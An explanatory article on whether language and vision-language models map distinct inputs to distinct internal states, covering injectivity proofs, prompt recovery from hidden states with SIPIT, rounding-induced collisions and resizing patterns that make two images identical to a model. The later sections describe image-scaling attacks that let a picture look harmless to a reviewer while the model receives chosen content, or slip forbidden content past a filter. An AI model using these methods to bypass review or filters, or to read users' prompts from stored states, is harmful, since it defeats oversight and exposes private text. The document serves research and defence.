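The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. The model is built from operations such as multiplication, exponentials and smooth activation functions, so h is real-analytic. This means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane. Suppose a toy model with parameters p and q maps the prompt "ab" to the state p + 2q and "ba" to q + 2p. The prompts collide only if p = q, which is a line in the plane of possible parameters, and a random point in the plane has probability zero of landing on that line.

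To show that h is not zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues find one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different states. If the last tokens differ, they switch off all the layers, so that the state is the token's vector, and choose different vectors for the two tokens. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, they set one attention head so that the last position takes nearly all its information from the first position where the prompts differ. The collision set for each pair of prompts therefore has no volume. Since there are finitely many pairs, the union of their collision sets also has no volume, and random starting parameters fall outside it with probability one.

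Gradient descent also keeps the parameters out of the collision sets with probability one. A step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. The determinant of this map's Jacobian measures how much the step expands or shrinks volumes, and it is zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else, a step can stretch or bend a region of parameters but can't reduce its volume to zero. The parameters therefore still have a continuous distribution after every step, and such a distribution gives the collision sets probability zero. The argument works for any choice of training batches.

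Collisions remain possible by design. If a developer gives two tokens exactly the same vector, prompts that differ only in those tokens collide.

### Searching for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia, web pages and Python code, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

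A more targeted search started from the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, this produced about 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

The researchers also tested prompts that call for the same next word. They took 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", but the smallest distance between any two final states in Llama-3.1-8B was 6.2, so the states still depended on the earlier passage.

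These searches cover a tiny share of possible prompts and would almost certainly miss a collision between two unusual ones. They are better evidence that ordinary prompts stay well apart than that collisions never occur.

If different prompts produce different hidden states, the prompt should be recoverable from those states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for the second position, and so on. For a prompt of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length.

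SIPIT uses gradients to try the most promising tokens first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with about 65 minutes when trying tokens in random order. It also recovered every prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Anyone who obtains a prompt's hidden states from such a model can therefore read the prompt, so a service that stores these states is in effect storing its users' text.

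Recovering prompts with SIPIT tests only part of what the theorem covers. At each position, SIPIT only has to distinguish prompts that have the same beginning and differ in one token. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on GPT-2, also uses the states at every position. It notes that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer but doesn't make the answer easy to compute.

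### What rounding changes

The proof assumes numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. GPT-2 Small accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are 50,257^1,024, or about 2^15,992, prompts of the maximum length. Its last-token state has 768 numbers. If each takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^(768 × 16) = 2^12,288 possible states, so on average at least about 2^3,704 prompts share each one.

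By this count, some prompts of 787 tokens or more must collide. With 32 bits per number, there are up to 2^24,576 states, enough that the count no longer implies any collisions. Models that accept longer prompts need more precision to avoid these forced collisions. Llama-3.1-8B has states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so with 16-bit numbers, some prompts of about 3,900 tokens or more must collide.

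The claim by Nikolaou and colleagues that "in practical training pipelines, injectivity is guaranteed" is too strong for states stored in 16 bits. However, the count does not show whether any two meaningful prompts collide, because nearly all the prompts in it are gibberish.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) builds limited precision into its assumptions. Suppose that a model can't distinguish inputs closer together than ε, and that its inputs consist of m vectors of d numbers each and lie within a distance r of zero. It can then distinguish at most

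(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

inputs. The number is enormous for any real model, but it is finite.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how rounding states affects collisions in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, using 100,000 texts. The models computed their states with 16-bit numbers, and no two states were identical. Rounding to 8 bits per number created no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values for each number, created 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

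Whether rounding can cause a collision depends on how far apart the states are. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states, and suppose that rounding moves each of their d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ. Each number then moves by at most δ/2, and the whole state by at most √d × δ/2. Two states can't meet if each moves by less than m/2, so collisions are impossible when

δ < m / √d

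For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so the step must be smaller than 1/64 of the smallest distance. Coarser rounding may cause collisions but doesn't have to.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. This is consistent with von Strauss's result because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes its states with higher precision, while rounding the states themselves can make two different states identical.

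Rounding also affects the part of the proof about training. Von Strauss points out that parameters stored with finite precision lie on a finite grid, so the argument about volumes does not strictly apply. His version of the proof covers smooth optimisers such as Adam, but not the common practice of clipping large gradients during training.

The activation functions also have to be smooth. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 well-known models they checked meet this condition. ReLU does not meet it. If a ReLU receives −p for one prompt and −2p for another, it returns zero for both whenever p is positive, which is half of all possible values of p, so the collision set can have volume. This does not prove that models with ReLU have collisions, since other connections can carry the difference past the ReLU.

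The theorem also sets no minimum distance between states. Two states that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place satisfy it, although ordinary computers would not store the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find a detail of the prompt in a state, missing information can't be the reason. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but in a real model the difference may be too small for any later component to use, or rounding may have removed it.

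### Could a similar argument work for images?

If pixel values could be any real numbers, Brouwer's theorem implies that an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs would have exact collisions whatever its parameters. The argument for prompts fails for such images because there are uncountably many pairs of them. The set of parameters for which a given pair collides may have zero volume, but the sets for all pairs together can fill the whole parameter space.

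However, there are finitely many 8-bit images of any given size, so a similar argument might apply to them. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, and the sketch that follows is not part of their theorem. Two different images of the size the encoder accepts differ in at least one pixel value, and some setting of the parameters should pass that difference on to the encoder's output. If the encoder is a real-analytic function of its parameters, nearly all other settings then separate the two images as well. With random starting parameters and exact arithmetic, the encoder would give every 8-bit image of that size its own embedding. A full proof would also have to show that training an image encoder, for example with CLIP's contrastive loss, preserves this property.

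A small example shows how an encoder can have collisions among real-valued inputs but none among whole-number inputs. Let an encoder turn two numbers into one:

(x, y) → x + √2 × y

The inputs (√2, 0) and (0, 1) collide, but two different whole-number inputs never do, because √2 is irrational. Rounding can still make their outputs identical. For example, (239, 0) and (0, 169) give 239 and about 239.002, which both round to 239.00 at two decimal places. Even if the sketch is right, it gives little protection in practice, because embedding matching needs only near-collisions, and rounding turns some of those into exact ones.

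The same reasoning applies to the null-space patterns that Liu and colleagues computed for the first layer of some vision transformers. Saving the altered picture as an 8-bit file rounds the patterns' fractional entries, which usually leaves a small difference after the first layer.

The sketch needs at least one setting of the parameters that separates the two images. No such setting exists if a fixed step before the encoder has already made them identical. Resizing images and CLIP's conversion of text to lower case are both steps of this kind.

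### How resizing can erase a visible pattern

When bicubic resizing halves the width of a picture, it can erase the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) that Cakiroglu and colleagues add to four neighbouring columns. The eight weights behind each output pixel are

(−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3) / 256

The weights add up to 1, so a plain grey area keeps its brightness. The next output pixel uses the same weights two columns further along.

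If the pattern starts at the first, third, fifth or seventh weight of one output pixel, it also starts an even number of columns from the first weight of each of the other output pixels. It can then overlap the weights in only five ways, and it contributes zero in all five.

| Weights that overlap the pattern | Contribution, before dividing by 256 |
|---|---|
| −3, −9 (last two entries of the pattern) | −9 + 9 = 0 |
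| −3, −9, 29, 111 | −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| 29, 111, 111, 29 | 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| 111, 29, −9, −3 | 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| −9, −3 (first two entries of the pattern) | −9 + 9 = 0 |

The pattern's effect depends on its position. One column further along, it can line up with the weights −9, 29, 111 and 111, and its contribution is −9 − 87 + 333 − 111 = 126. This changes the output pixel by about half the strength of the pattern.

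At a strength of 20, the pattern changes four grey pixels from 128 each to 148, 68, 188 and 108. Repeating it across the picture and over several rows produces a visible striped band. In the main experiments, one picture had two such bands and the other had three, so a question about the number of bands had a different correct answer for each picture. After the horizontal resizing, the two pictures are identical, and the vertical resizing can't restore the difference.

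Pixel values are whole numbers, so the pattern must consist of whole numbers too. In 72 attempts, the researchers computed a pattern with fractional entries from the null space and rounded it. None of the rounded patterns vanished completely during resizing, and about 1% of the values in the resized pictures still differed. The successful method searches for patterns with exact arithmetic, which is possible because common image software stores the resizing weights as whole numbers.

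Cakiroglu and colleagues proved that such patterns exist for every resizing method of this type that shrinks the picture, provided the picture is wide enough. A shrunken row has fewer pixels than the original, so there are fewer equations to satisfy than values to choose. The equations therefore have a solution whose entries are fractions, and multiplying it by a common denominator gives whole numbers.

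Those numbers may be far too large, because an 8-bit pixel value can change by at most 255. For bicubic resizing by a factor of two, the largest entry is 3, and no other pattern has a smaller maximum. For the Lanczos filter at the same factor, every pattern away from the picture's edges contains an entry of at least 63,150. For bicubic resizing by a factor of 1.5, that minimum is about 28 billion.

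The team applied this test to 20 bicubic resizing configurations based on released models. It found usable patterns for 17 of them, all with factors of 2, 3, 4 or 6. It ruled out the construction for the other three, which had factors of 1.5 and 2.5. Avoiding whole-number factors does not always prevent such patterns, since the simpler bilinear filter has one at a factor of 3.01.

### Why more reasoning cannot help

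Cakiroglu and colleagues call two images a certified pair if the same question has a different correct answer for each, but the images are identical after preprocessing. They confirm that the preprocessed images are identical by comparing cryptographic hashes of everything the preprocessing software outputs.

No model can beat chance on such a pair. Suppose a model has to judge whether a proposed answer is right, and the answer is right for image A but wrong for image B. Because the model receives identical data for both images, it accepts the answer with the same probability p. It is correct with probability p on A and 1 − p on B, which averages exactly one half. The same limit applies if the model reasons for longer or takes a vote among many attempts. If a tenth of the pairs in a test are certified, no model can score above 95% on average.

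The proof assumes that no information about the picture reaches the model by another route, such as a second copy at higher resolution. New information from the original picture can help only if it includes the relevant detail. On 80 certified pairs, giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B a sharper view of the centre of the picture improved its accuracy on 13 pairs, lowered it on 7 and made no difference on 60.

A near-collision doesn't come with this guarantee. The best average accuracy that any classifier can reach on a pair is

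½ × (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the data the model may receive for the two images. It is 0 if the two probability distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Without randomness in preprocessing, any difference at all makes it 1, so a perfect classifier exists. This is why the high similarity of CLIP-blind pairs does not prove that the encoder has lost the detail that distinguishes them.

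Chance performance does not prove an exact collision either. When Cakiroglu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B similar striped pictures without shrinking them, its average accuracy was still between 49.75% and 50.28%. The model's scores for the two pictures in each pair differed, so the data it received were not identical, but it failed to use the difference.

Certified pairs can also test rules for when a model should reason for longer. One such rule, based on the model's confidence, called for more reasoning on all 80 pairs, although this could not raise expected accuracy on any of them.

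### Tests on vision-language models

The researchers tested their method on three models. VisualPRM-8B was the hardest because the pattern has to vanish when the picture is shrunk by either of two factors. The model receives nine parts of the picture, each shrunk by a factor of two, and the whole picture shrunk by a factor of six.

| Test | Identical after preprocessing |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15 of 15 pairs |
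| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 of 10 pairs |
| VisualPRM-8B | 20 of 20 pairs |
| Control: patterns that resizing does not erase | 0 of 45 pairs |
| Control: no shrinking | 0 of 30 pairs |
| Control: rounded fractional patterns | 0 of 72 attempts |

The team measured the models' scores on 18 certified pairs, and the scores for the two pictures in each pair were exactly equal. The scores differed for all 18 matching controls. The method also worked in all 24 attempts on the preprocessing software of four other models.

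The LLaVA-1.5 result shows that resizing can cause an exact collision even in a model whose encoder returns more numbers than the resized picture contains.

Such collisions are probably rare in ordinary use. None of the 200 benchmark pictures had an original size that led to a whole-number resizing factor, so the researchers first resized each picture to 896 by 896 pixels. Adding the pattern at a strength of 20 then produced certified pairs for 48 pictures, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. In the other pictures, some pixels were too dark or too bright to change by the required amount. The study does not measure how many of a model's everyday errors come from resizing.

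An attacker can choose a suitable picture size, but the attack depends on the exact pixel values reaching the resizing step, so JPEG compression after the pattern is added can break the match. The method also fails if the model receives the picture at its original resolution.

A system can still have collisions even if the researchers' test finds none, because the test covers only patterns that disappear no matter which picture they are added to. Resizing software also rounds its output to whole numbers, which can make two different pictures identical even when the difference between them would not disappear if added to other pictures.

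### Image-scaling attacks

Image-scaling attacks also exploit resizing, but they make chosen content appear in the shrunken picture instead of making a difference disappear. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering them in 2017. As *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes the method, the attacker starts with a source picture S and a target picture T, and looks for a small change Δ that meets two conditions:

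- S + Δ looks like S at full size.
- S + Δ looks like T after shrinking.

This is possible because many resizing methods do not use all pixels equally, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The simplest method keeps only one pixel from each block. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height this way keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker can control the entire shrunken picture by changing only those pixels.

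The attacker needs to know about the resizing step but not the model. A person who reviews the full-size picture may find it harmless while the model receives something malicious. Conversely, a person may see forbidden content that an automatic filter accepts.

An image-scaling attack exploits oversensitivity, because a change that people barely notice replaces the whole shrunken picture. A certified pair instead exploits excessive invariance, because people can see the difference between its two images but both shrink to the same picture.

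A defence against image-scaling attacks can leave exact collisions possible. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* lists area scaling among the ways to prevent these attacks. Area scaling gives every pixel in a block equal weight, so an attacker can no longer control the result through a few pixels. But if one pixel in a block becomes 20 steps brighter and another becomes 20 steps darker, the block's average stays the same. Cakiroglu and colleagues found exact collisions for this kind of averaging at every resizing factor for which they could reproduce the software's calculation.
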